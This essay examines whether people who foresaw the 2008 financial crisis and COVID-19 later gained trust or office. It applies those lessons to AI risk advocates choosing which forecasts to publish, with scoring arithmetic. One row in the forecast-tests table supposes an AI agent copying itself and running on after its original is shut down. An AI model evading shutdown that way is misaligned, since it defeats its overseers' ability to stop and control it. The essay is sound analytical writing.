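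Many other economists expected a different crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking says they had focused closely on the "China problem", and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found in 2011 that the fund's staff had worried mainly about a disorderly fall in the dollar. Anyone who had predicted only "a crisis" could have claimed to be right, so Bezemer was wise to insist on the link between housing and recession.

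The table adds three people who had official posts when they gave their warnings, but who are not among Bezemer's twelve.

| Warner | Post at the time | Warning | Timing given | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooksley Born | Head of an American financial regulator | 1998: nobody is watching the risks in private derivatives | None | Member of the official inquiry into the crisis |
| William White | Economic adviser, Bank for International Settlements | 2003: credit booms can end in crisis even when inflation is low | None | Chair of an OECD review committee; adviser to Germany's chancellor |
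| Raghuram Rajan | Chief economist, IMF | 2005: finance has become more likely to suffer a meltdown | None | Governor of India's central bank |
| Nouriel Roubini | Professor, New York University | 2005–06: house prices will fall 30% and cause a recession | Within three years for prices; 2007 for the recession | Consulting and academic posts |
| Robert Shiller | Professor, Yale | 2005–06: falling house prices may cause a recession | "Sooner than most of us expected" | Academic posts |
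| Steve Keen | Associate professor, Western Sydney | 2006: excessive debt will cause a recession | Perhaps already under way | Academic posts |

### Born's early vindication

Born ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency. She worried about over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties arrange privately and whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Nobody had to report these contracts, so regulators couldn't tell how much risk they carried. In May 1998 Born published a "concept release" with broad questions about whether the market needed more regulation.

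Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* cites handwritten notes of an April meeting at which Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the idea left the financial community "petrified". It also reports that on the day Born published, Rubin issued a joint statement of "grave concerns" with Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, a lawyer who knew Born says that she lacked their prominence and that they probably saw her as someone from a minor agency trying to expand her powers.

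Events supported Born within four months. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on derivatives and other assets, almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve organised a $3.6 billion private rescue. In a speech, *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital* (CFTC, 1998), Born pointed out that the concept release had already raised most of the issues, including excessive borrowing and a lack of transparency. Congress responded in October by forbidding the agency to act for six months. Born left in June 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of these derivatives from regulation. Because the rescue had worked, her opponents could perhaps take it as a sign that the system could cope.

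By June 2008 the contracts covered assets with a face value of $673 trillion, up from $95 trillion at the end of 2000. The insurer AIG, which needed an enormous government bailout, had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related products through derivatives. Levitt and former president Bill Clinton expressed regret, and in 2010 Congress adopted Born's policy, 12 years late, by telling the CFTC to regulate most of the market. Born served on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission from 2009 to 2011, according to FIA's *Brooksley Born*, but it investigated the crisis and had no power to make rules. She had retired from her law firm in 2002, so she may not have wanted a bigger job.

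### The proposal the BIS had ready

White was economic adviser from 1995 to 2008 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which is owned by central banks and does research for them. In 2003 he and his colleague Claudio Borio presented a paper at Jackson Hole, the central bankers' annual gathering in Wyoming. They argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt, because people feel safe and borrow more. They said central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain a credit boom even when prices are stable, and regulators should make banks build up reserves in good times.

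Baker (2020), in *Tower of Contrarian Thinking*, reports that the Americans in the audience were especially critical. Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who would succeed him, rejected the idea of using interest rates to counter bubbles, and nobody engaged seriously with the paper's main argument. A Bank of England team developing similar ideas kept its work private because it saw little interest in them.

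The warning gave no date, but it came with signs anyone could check. One was the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and that ratio's long-term trend. In 2002 Borio and another colleague had found that the best signal of a coming crisis was a credit gap above four percentage points together with share prices more than 40% above trend.

The proposal for banks had an even longer history. In October 1999 the general manager of the BIS, Andrew Crockett, asked the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, whether banks should hold more capital in booms to absorb losses in slumps. The committee opposed the idea in March 2000. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, told the committee to develop such a rule, which became part of the new international standards known as Basel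 III.

Baker thinks this was partly because the BIS had already done the work when governments suddenly needed a plan. The BIS also had allies. Economists connected with the London School of Economics had made similar criticisms since 2001, and a Bank of England official told Baker that a 2009 report by some of these academics and Crockett did the most to persuade central banks, which the official put down to the academics' standing. British and Canadian officials who liked the idea were also well placed in the G20 reform talks. Baker may be a little kind to the BIS, since the chapter relies partly on interviews with its staff and Borio co-edited the book, but the dates alone are impressive.

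White left the BIS in June 2008. According to IRPP's *William R. White*, he then helped advise the German chancellor on G20 issues until 2012 and chaired the economic review committee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2009 to 2018. Central banks were less willing to take his advice on interest rates, and the BIS was still arguing for it in 2016.

The post-crisis rules may not last either. In a 2025 Jamaica Gleaner article, Howard Davies describes American moves away from them. Stephen Miran, a policymaker, had questioned the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold, a requirement that also drew on BIS ideas.

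### Rajan's small probability

Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, warned another Jackson Hole audience about how investment managers were paid. They gained more from high returns than they lost from poor ones, which encouraged them to take risks that would pay well in most years and occasionally cause a disaster. They also had reason to copy each other, since nobody would single them out for losses that everyone else had suffered too. Rajan also warned that banks were selling most of the risk on their loans but keeping the most volatile part, and might be unable to supply cash in an emergency.

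Rajan thought all this might have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and said nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system. If he meant 5% and most people in the room would have said 1%, the crisis is evidence for his estimate over theirs by 5 to 1.

Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* by defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which placed great trust in private interest and new technology. SBS's *IMF 'ignored warnings on coming crisis'* reports that the IMF's watchdog found the fund had not followed up on Rajan's warning, even though he was its top economist.

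Rajan became governor of India's central bank in 2013, the most powerful office any of the six gained. His reputation for having foreseen the crisis presumably helped, but as a former chief economist of the IMF he was a natural candidate anyway. Stanley Fischer, once the IMF's second-in-command, had become governor of the Bank of Israel in 2005 without having predicted any such crisis.

### Three professors

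Roubini's warning was the most specific of the six. In the summer of 2005 he said that house prices, adjusted for inflation, would probably fall by at least 30% over the next three years. They did fall that far, but it took longer than three years. In August 2006 he wrote that the housing slump alone was enough to trigger an American recession. *USA Today* reported that December that only a handful of economists expected housing to cause one.

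Nouriel Roubini advised the White House and the Treasury before the crisis, but seems to have held no comparable government post since. His website lists consulting, investment and university positions, and still prominently features his 2006 warning. The crisis brought him fame and clients, but he may have had more official influence before it.

Shiller was more cautious, writing in 2005 that a worldwide recession was not inevitable but was a much more serious risk than most people admitted. He had also published a book on the stock-market bubble in March 2000, just as it burst, so he had been right about two bubbles. He shared a Nobel prize in 2013, but it is hard to name a rule that governments adopted because of him. The house-price index he developed with Karl Case is influential, but it doesn't depend on his forecasts.

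Keen had the least standing. He started giving interviews in December 2005, because policymakers seemed unaware of the danger, and later set up a website about debt. He forecast that Australian debt would rise from 147% of national income in late 2006 to more than 160% a year later. After the crisis he ran a university department in London, but central banks still relied mainly on the kind of model he criticises.

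### Later forecasts

Roubini kept predicting disasters. In 2022 he forecast a deep American recession by the end of the year and called people who still hoped for a soft landing "delusional", according to Fortune (2022). That October he predicted "massive insolvencies and cascading financial crises" around the world in the coming years. The American economy grew in 2022 and 2023. Some banks failed in March 2023, and Fortune (2023) wrote that his words seemed "prescient", but no global cascade followed.

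One confident wrong forecast can cancel out a famous correct one. Suppose Roubini gave a housing-led recession a 70% chance in 2006, when a typical economist gave it 10%. The recession that followed favours him by 7 to 1. Suppose also that "delusional" meant he gave a soft landing a 5% chance in 2022, when a typical economist gave it 50%. The soft landing that followed counts against him by 10 to 1. Over both forecasts, he would be slightly behind the typical economist. These probabilities are invented, but a reader who remembers only the 2006 forecast will trust him too much.

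Meredith Whitney became prominent even faster, through a single forecast. In November 2007, as a bank analyst, she warned that Citigroup urgently needed money. She received death threats, and then Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars. In December 2010 she said on *60 Minutes* that American states and cities could see 50 to 100 sizeable bond defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that people should start worrying about them within 12 months. Nothing close to that happened. Denrell and Fang's research on extreme forecasts suggests that such a miss is not very surprising.

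Her reputation survived in some places. IMD's *What do those who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis expect today?* (2025) presents her as the "Oracle of Wall Street" and doesn't mention the bonds. Most of the seven forecasters it surveys were worried again. Gary Shilling, who has been predicting slumps since 1969, rated the danger at eight out of ten. Stephan Schulmeister thought the risk of a crash was low but that one would come eventually. Few gave a date. Journalists were still asking for their opinions seventeen years after the crisis, so attention can last, but that doesn't mean anyone acts on what they say.

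White and Keen have also struggled to repeat their success. In January 2016 White said the situation was worse than in 2007 (*Financial apocalypse*, International Business Times UK), but no comparable crisis followed in the next few years. Keen lost a bet that Australian house prices would fall sharply, and in 2010 he settled it by walking from Canberra to the country's highest mountain.

### Officials who gave no warning

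Many people who had dismissed the warnings kept their positions or moved to higher ones. Rubin joined Citigroup after leaving the Treasury and recommended that it take more risk. He stayed until January 2009 and earned more than $115 million there. Lawrence Summers, who as Rubin's deputy had opposed Born, became director of President Obama's National Economic Council. Bernanke got a second term at the Federal Reserve. Kohn later joined the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the whole financial system, the kind of danger Rajan had described.

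In 2009 Obama nominated Gary Gensler, who had worked at the Treasury under Rubin and Summers, to Born's old job. At the confirmation hearing, Senator Tom Harkin read out Gensler's 1999 testimony, in which Gensler "positively unambiguously" agreed with Summers in opposing regulation (Hayes 2009). Senator Bernie Sanders held up the vote. The American Prospect reports that Gensler admitted his mistake and promised to regulate derivatives.

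Gensler kept the promise. According to the CFTC's *Former Commissioners*, the agency put the new rules into effect under him, and he stayed until January 2014. An advocate who cares mainly about the policy should be happy with a converted opponent, who may also find it easier to reassure the people who resisted the original warning. But Gensler's appointment had little to do with the warner's own credit.

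The IMF's watchdog found a similar imbalance inside the fund. Senior staff said that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was punished for a wrong assessment that matched everyone else's. Rajan had said much the same about investment managers. Officials can expect to be forgiven for missing a crisis if too many others missed it for governments to replace them all.

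### What being right added

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) provides the best evidence that vindication can bring influence. Regulators rejected its proposal on bank capital before the crisis and adopted much the same proposal afterward. But the crisis would have made them more interested in such a rule even if nobody had predicted it. The BIS also had a plan ready, good contacts and respected academic allies, so it is hard to tell how much its record of accurate warnings helped.

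Among individuals, rank before the crisis seems to explain later office better than the quality of the forecast does. Born, White and Rajan didn't say when a crisis would come, but they had more official influence afterwards than Roubini or Keen, who did. This doesn't mean that being vague helped them, because senior officials tend to speak cautiously and are more likely than outsiders to get another senior post whether or not they have predicted anything. White, for example, had been deputy governor of the Bank of Canada before he joined the BIS.

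Six people, chosen because they were right and because their careers differed, can't show how much vindication helps on average. Bezemer's list of twelve is not much better. None of the twelve seems to have gone on to run a central bank, a finance ministry or a financial regulator. Richebächer died in August 2007, but even if being right had raised each of the other eleven's chances of such a job to 10%, a huge advantage, there would still be about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none of them got one. Some probably didn't want one, and the list leaves out people who gave equally good warnings but never became known.

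In these cases, being proved right didn't reliably lead to office, and a serious miss didn't always end a forecaster's fame. A warning can shape the rules a decade after experts reject it. But nearly all the influence came after the disaster, which would be too late for AI risk advocates. The closest parallel to what they hope for is Born's position in the autumn of 1998. A near-disaster had just supported her warning, ten years before the real one, but she still wasn't allowed to keep asking questions.

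## What became of those who warned of a pandemic

Epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for decades before COVID-19. Unlike the people who warned of the 2008 financial crisis, they needed trust most during the disaster, because governments had to decide how to respond. They needed it again afterwards, to persuade governments to prepare for the next pandemic. AI risk advocates are in a similar position, since they want people to believe in a danger and also to accept a particular remedy.

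### Warnings before 2020

Michael Osterholm directs an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. He expected a pandemic to halt world trade, and in a 2005 essay in Foreign Affairs he asked governments and businesses for a detailed plan for its first months. *The Pandemic Prophecy*, a Minnesota Monthly profile from about 2006, lists his more specific worries: American hospitals kept few spare masks, nearly all their ventilators were in use during an ordinary flu season, and the raw materials for 80% of the country's medicines came from abroad.

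Shortages of masks and ventilators became serious problems in 2020. But Osterholm had been thinking mainly of H5N1 bird flu, which he called "a 1918-like virus" and thought could easily kill 180 million people in a year. H5N1 has not caused a pandemic. He also gave no date, saying a pandemic might start the next day or in ten years.

The arrival of a pandemic by 2020 is weak evidence that Osterholm was good at forecasting. The profile counts ten flu pandemics in 300 years, or one every 30 years on average. Somebody who knew only that could have put the chance of at least one in the next 15 years at 40%, since 1 − (29/30)¹⁵ is about 0.40. Even if Osterholm had said 80%, the outcome would favour his forecast over that one by only 2 to 1. His list of shortages is better evidence that he understood the subject.

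He already had a good record when he gave these warnings. In the 1980s he had disagreed with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about the cause of toxic shock syndrome, and had turned out to be right. The science journalist Wendy Orent still attacked him in The New Republic in 2005, under the headline "Chicken Little". She argued that a flu as deadly as the one in 1918 was unlikely to evolve again. But he did get a hearing, including a full hour on Oprah Winfrey's television show. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress provided about half.

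In *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, Osterholm and Olshaker (2020) complain that the agency Congress created in 2006 to develop emergency vaccines and drugs had to ask for new money every year, and that the national stockpile of medical supplies was never large enough for a crisis like COVID-19.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a widely watched 2015 TED talk that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would more likely be an infectious virus than a war. Gates had less need than Osterholm to be believed, because he could pay for some of the remedy himself. His foundation was among the first funders of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which began in 2017 with $460 million to develop vaccines against new diseases. Osterholm and Olshaker say CEPI played a central part in the early work on a COVID-19 vaccine.

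The pandemic made Gates's talk famous, but some people took his foresight as a sign that he had planned the pandemic. That suspicion was absurd. An AI executive who correctly predicts harm from the industry's own products could face a similar but less absurd suspicion.

The last big warning came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert body convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO). Its report, *A World at Risk* (2019), appeared on 18 September 2019, about three months before the first reports from Wuhan, and listed seven urgent actions for leaders to take. The board warned of a "fast-moving airborne pandemic" that could kill up to 80 million people, according to CEPI's announcement of the report. At the launch, the head of the WHO admitted that this was "not a new message" and that "we have not been listening" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual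 Report Launch*, 2019).

The timing was luck. The board hadn't predicted an outbreak that winter, and no government could have carried out its recommendations in three months.

### A warning from inside the American government

In January 2020 Rick Bright was running BARDA, the US agency for emergency vaccines and drugs. That month a mask manufacturer told him that America's mask supply was "at imminent risk". Bright pressed the officials responsible, but they took five weeks to start collecting information from mask producers, according to a summary of his later complaint by the campaign group Public Citizen. The complaint describes the response to his warnings as "indifference which then developed into hostility", ABC News reports.

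In April the government moved Bright to a lesser post. He said this was because he had resisted pressure to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump favoured as a treatment for COVID-19. KFF Health News reports that other officials replied that he had signed the request to authorise the drug. By his own account, he had been quarrelling with his superiors about contracts before the pandemic. Trump called him a disgruntled employee, according to CBS News' *The government whistleblower who says the Trump administration's coronavirus response has cost lives*. It is hard to know how much his warning contributed to his removal.

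Michigan Public's *Ousted Scientist Says His Pandemic Warnings Were Dismissed As 'Commotion'* (2020) reports that Bright told Congress in May 2020 that without a stronger response the country could face the "darkest winter in modern history". The following winter was the deadliest period of the pandemic in the United States. By then Joe Biden had won the presidential election and appointed both Bright and Osterholm to his COVID-19 advisory board. Bright regained influence within months without convincing the officials who had ignored him, because voters elected a new president who already agreed with him.

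### The vaccination campaign of 1976

Officials who hesitate to act on a pandemic warning can point to 1976, when their predecessors acted on one and regretted it. Early that year, two army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with what looked like flu. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and that blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, then head of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the entire country at a cost of $134 million, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

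Vaccination began on 1 October, but the pandemic never came. More than 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, after being vaccinated, and The New York Times called the affair a "fiasco", according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*. The government stopped the campaign in December. About a quarter of Americans had received the vaccine by then, and a new head of the CDC soon replaced Sencer, according to Barker's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccine*. Sencer later ran New York City's health department.

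Sencer's warning was defensible, since a virus like the 1918 one would have been worth preparing for even if it had only a small chance of spreading. The bigger mistake was to commit to vaccinating everyone and then keep going when the virus did not spread beyond the base. Congress's auditors later recommended that officials who have to act on very little evidence set dates in advance for formally reconsidering their decisions. Klein, writing for History, says Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar also blamed Congress for undermining confidence in the vaccine by protecting the manufacturers from lawsuits.

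### The 2009 pandemic and its inquiries

In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of a different swine flu, which proved much milder than many had feared. The following year the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Critics also suspected that vaccine makers had influenced the WHO. In 2011 an independent committee reviewing the WHO's response found no evidence of this, though it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The committee also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

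The word "pandemic" caused part of the trouble. The WHO's criteria for declaring one were based on how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, so the declaration was correct by those criteria. But many people understandably took it as a prediction of mass death. A similar misunderstanding of what an expert meant did even more damage to one British scientist.

### How critics used Neil Ferguson's old numbers

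Neil Ferguson is a mathematical epidemiologist at Imperial College London. In March 2020 his team estimated that more than 500,000 people in Britain could die of COVID-19 within two years if the government did nothing, and many people credit that figure with pushing the country into lockdown. In May the writer Matt Ridley and the politician David Davis argued in The Daily Telegraph that Ferguson had a poor track record (quoted in Bartholomew's Notes, *A Note on a Media Version of Neil Ferguson's "Track Record"*, 2020). A graphic making similar claims spread on social media, and The Ferret, a Scottish investigative site, traced where its numbers came from.

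| Figure that critics quoted | What it originally meant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 British deaths from COVID-19 | Deaths over two years if the government took no measures | Britain locked down on 23 March 2020 |
| 65,000 British deaths from swine flu (2009) | The government's "reasonable worst-case" for planning, based on his modelling | 457 deaths |
| 200 million deaths from bird flu (2005) | A remark to a newspaper, scaling up the 1918 pandemic to a larger population | 455 deaths |
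| Up to 136,000 deaths from mad cow disease | An upper limit; a 2002 paper gave a range of 50 to 50,000 | 178 deaths since 1995 |
| 150,000 deaths from foot-and-mouth disease | The Ferret found no such forecast | No reported human deaths |

The Ferret rated the graphic "False", which seems right on the whole. Critics had presented upper limits and worst cases as predictions, and one of the figures seems to have no source. The 500,000 figure can't count as a failed prediction, because it described a Britain without the measures the government then took.

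But Ferguson's record had flaws. In the bird flu remark he said the world had six times as many people as in 1918, when the true figure was about three and a half times, and he ended with "probably". A range from 50 to 50,000 is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it. The Spectator (2020) raises a better objection. In 2009 his team thought swine flu would most likely kill 0.4% of cases, but it killed 0.026% of the people infected. Some of that gap arises because many infected people never become recorded cases, but a best estimate about 15 times too high still needs explaining.

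Ferguson himself told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that the published swine flu projections had not communicated the likely risks clearly. If forecasters publish a worst case, their opponents are likely to quote it later as the forecast.

Ministers still listened to him in March 2020 despite these old numbers. Critics used them most after the lockdown, when millions of people were bearing the burdens of a policy they associated with him. An advocate whose warnings have never burdened anyone may likewise find that nobody examines their record closely until a government acts on it.

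### The bloggers who saw the smoke

The rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning more accurately, were among the people who worried early about COVID-19. Many of them also worry about AI, and Yudkowsky founded their best-known forum, LessWrong. In late February 2020, a rationalist blogger named Jacob published "Seeing the Smoke" on the blog Put A Number On It. The title refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which researchers pumped smoke into a room. Of the students who were alone, 75% went to investigate, but 90% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke ignored it too. Jacob thought people were ignoring the virus for the same reason, to avoid looking silly.

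The post reached Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, who later said that it and a Slate Star Codex post had helped him and others in Downing Street "realise we were going terribly wrong". In 2021 he was still using the post's image, telling a House of Commons committee that the western world had "failed to see the smoke" in January 2020.

UnHerd's *Can Dominic Cummings read the room?* (2021) extends this credit to warnings about AI. Its author, the science writer Tom Chivers, notes that Jacob borrowed the smoke metaphor from an essay by Yudkowsky about AI causing human extinction, and suggests that perhaps people should take that danger more seriously too. Advocates hope trust will carry over in this way, but Chivers had already written a book about the subject.

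The rationalists were less early than their admirers sometimes suggest. Osterholm warned of a pandemic on 20 January. By 25 January, Imperial College had estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others, according to a timeline by Windows on Theory (2020). The CDC told Americans to prepare for severe disruption two days before "Seeing the Smoke" appeared. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* concludes that the forum was about as useful a warning as lunch with Chinese-American colleagues, though it praises one early post that estimated at least a 2% chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year.

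Rationalists were still ahead of many journalists and of British policy. The Diff's *Why Did One Internet Subculture Spot Covid-19 So Early?* argues that the problem suited them because they judge a danger by its average outcome instead of its most likely one. An outbreak with a 99% chance of killing a few thousand people and a 1% chance of killing 30 million would kill over 300,000 on average. Rationalists who worry about AI often reason in the same way, so their early concern about COVID-19 resembles their warning about AI more closely than a forecast of benchmark scores does. But it is only one case, and by late February a pandemic was no longer unlikely.

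Some people did put more trust in those who had warned of a pandemic. Graham (2020), an investor popular with technologists, wrote in April that the epidemic was "the most accurate test of credibility we're ever likely to have". Aaronson, in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, says he became more confident that he could recognise people with good judgement, whether epidemiologists or rationalists, and that he should act on their worries. But Aaronson and Cummings were already reading the people who gave these warnings. Matthews, whose change of mind about AI is the clearest on record, bases his new trust on the technology and the forecasts about it. He mentions COVID-19 only to show how unprepared businesses were.

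Publicity could also backfire. The New York Times planned an article, supposed to be largely positive, about how early Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had seen the danger of COVID-19. The published article was critical, and Reason responded with *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says About Media Gatekeeping*.

### From the danger to the remedy

In November 2020, days after joining Biden's advisory board, Osterholm cited a correct forecast as he sought support for a national lockdown of four to six weeks, during which the government would borrow money to replace lost wages. He and Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, had proposed this in August. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Biden Covid Adviser Warns of a 4-to-6 Week National Lockdown*, the first reason he gave for listening to them was that "we predicted where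 we'd be right now".

Osterholm's call for a lockdown failed to win support, even though Biden had just chosen him as an adviser, cases were soaring as he had predicted, and almost everybody on Biden's side agreed about the danger. Two other members of the advisory board rebutted him in public, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports. *Biden adviser walks back earlier proposal calling for lockdown* (Tatum and Flaherty, 2020) reports that Biden's spokeswoman pointed to his campaign plan, and that Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, said the country wouldn't tolerate another lockdown. Within days Osterholm conceded that "nobody's going to support it".

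His colleagues had good reasons not to defer to him. Whether a lockdown was worthwhile depended on its economic cost, whether people would obey it, and how soon a vaccine would arrive. A correct forecast of case numbers gave little information about any of these.

*Changing British Minds* (Put Number On It, 2021) describes a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its author, who also wrote "Seeing the Smoke", calculated in June 2020 that it was safe to meet small groups of friends. The people who had "hailed my genius in February" now called him irresponsible and arrogant. He thinks they had wanted permission to start worrying but not to stop. If so, they had trusted him because he told them what they were ready to hear, not because they had confidence in his judgement. He also admits that a year later he still wasn't sure whether Britain had been right to lock down in March 2020.

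Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, shows why audiences are sometimes right to judge a person's warnings separately from the remedies they support. On 29 January 2020 he warned the National Security Council that the virus could endanger millions of Americans and cost trillions of dollars. He then became one of the government's most determined supporters of hydroxychloroquine, which turned out not to work against COVID-19. A listener could likewise accept that an advocate has been right about the danger of AI and still reasonably doubt that a pause would reduce it.

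### Preparing for the next pandemic

In November 2025 Osterholm was still directing his centre in Minnesota, according to George Mason University's *Improving Pandemic Readiness With Michael Osterholm And Gregory Koblentz* (2025). CIDRAP's *In the wake of COVID, Osterholm takes on 'The Big One'* describes his new book, which explores a pandemic caused by an even deadlier virus. His position had changed little in 20 years, perhaps by choice, since he had said in about 2006 that he had no ambitions beyond his office.

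He also doesn't think governments have learned much. In Time's *We're Even Less Prepared For the Next Pandemic After COVID-19, Expert Warns* (2025), he says that preparations are worse than before COVID-19. He was promoting a book, but recent American policy supports his claim. In 2025 the United States began to withdraw from the WHO, and in August it cancelled nearly $500 million of vaccine projects at BARDA, Bright's old agency. Other countries moved in the opposite direction that May, when the WHO's members adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics.

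In 2019, the monitoring board's chairs had called this pattern a "cycle of panic and neglect", in a foreword quoted in Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board*. Many of the recommendations experts made after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic had never been carried out properly.

Voters may be part of the reason. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not on preparation before one. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Yet the paper estimates that each dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

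By contrast, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that voters care about preparation as much as relief and that legislators underestimate this, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Their result and the earlier one could both be true if people support preparation when asked about it but don't notice whether their government has paid for it. Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to fund preparation.

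These studies concern storms and fires, and voters might treat pandemics or AI differently. But if Healy and Malhotra are right, a politician could fully believe a warning and still expect to gain more votes by waiting for the disaster and paying for relief.

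## Choosing which AI forecasts to stake a reputation on

AI risk advocates can choose which forecasts to publish, though they can't control whether voters reward preparation. Most possible forecasts about AI would earn them little trust, because the outcome will be known too late or is what everybody already expects.

### Five tests for a forecast

The table gives five tests an advocate could apply before publishing a forecast. Most of the examples are real. They come mainly from Cotra's list for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and from a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

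| Test | A forecast that passes | A forecast that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It comes due before the advocate needs the trust | AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027 | AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2045 |
| The audience expects something else | AI has a better than 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 (Erdil says 20%) | AI companies will launch products that defend against AI attacks |
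| It bears on the argument about risk | An AI agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after its original shuts down | An AI-generated game will be the most watched on Twitch |
| An outsider can judge it | AI will solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | "AGI 2027." |
| Nobody can easily game it | AI will match top players at a game that isn't out yet | AI will write 90% of code |

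A forecast must come due before the advocate expects to need the trust it could earn. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so even a forecast for the end of that year may come due too late for him. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, can wait longer. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These forecasts are clear, but readers can check only the first one soon, and the absence of AGI by 2027 would be only weak evidence against it.

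Outsiders may be unable to judge even a clearly worded forecast. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. No company will try this to settle a forecast, so whether it came true will have to be judged by what insiders believe.

The share of code that AI writes is easy to game, because a company could raise it by having AI write a lot of throwaway scripts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the share has no clear relationship to how much useful work AI adds. Benchmark scores can also be gamed. *AI and Its Consequences* gave an 85% chance that AI would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Unlike the problems in a future Olympiad, which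 haven't been written yet, that test's problems are public, so companies can train on similar ones.

A measure can also change after an honest forecaster has relied on it. Cotra's median forecast was that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR gets this figure by fitting a curve to each model's results, which gives the time horizon for any success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

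*h* is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% time horizon is only three hours, so a forecaster needs to state the success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the curve-fitting contained a mistake until March 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had timed humans on just five of them.

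By March, METR had put one new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the 24-hour forecast much too conservative and doubted that METR would still be able to measure the true figure by December. Cotra also works at METR, so a sceptic could object that the forecaster's own employer will settle the question. Forecasters would be safer specifying in advance which version of the measure they mean and what happens if nobody publishes a result.

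### How much a forecast can earn

The logarithmic score shows how much a forecaster can gain by disagreeing with the audience. Let *p* be the forecaster's probability and *q* the audience's. If *p* is correct, the forecaster's score will beat the audience's by an average of

*p* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose an advocate gives an event a 40% chance and the audience gives it 10%. If 40% is correct, the advocate's expected gain in log score over the audience is 0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. An advocate who correctly says 95% when the audience says 90% can expect to gain only about 0.017. The 40% forecast is riskier, because the advocate can expect to lose about 0.23 if the audience's 10% is correct. But it will still beat the audience's forecast on average as long as the true chance is above about 23%.

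However, an event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time. An audience that counts only hits and misses will therefore usually punish the more informative forecast, while nearly always rewarding the almost uninformative one. If misses also lose more trust than hits gain, as in the weight-guessing experiment, the damage will be greater.

Ideally, the advocate would find an event that they think is 70% likely and the audience thinks is 30% likely. The expected gain is then 0.34, and the event will probably happen. Disagreements that large are hard to find. According to Patel, even Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities are not hugely different.

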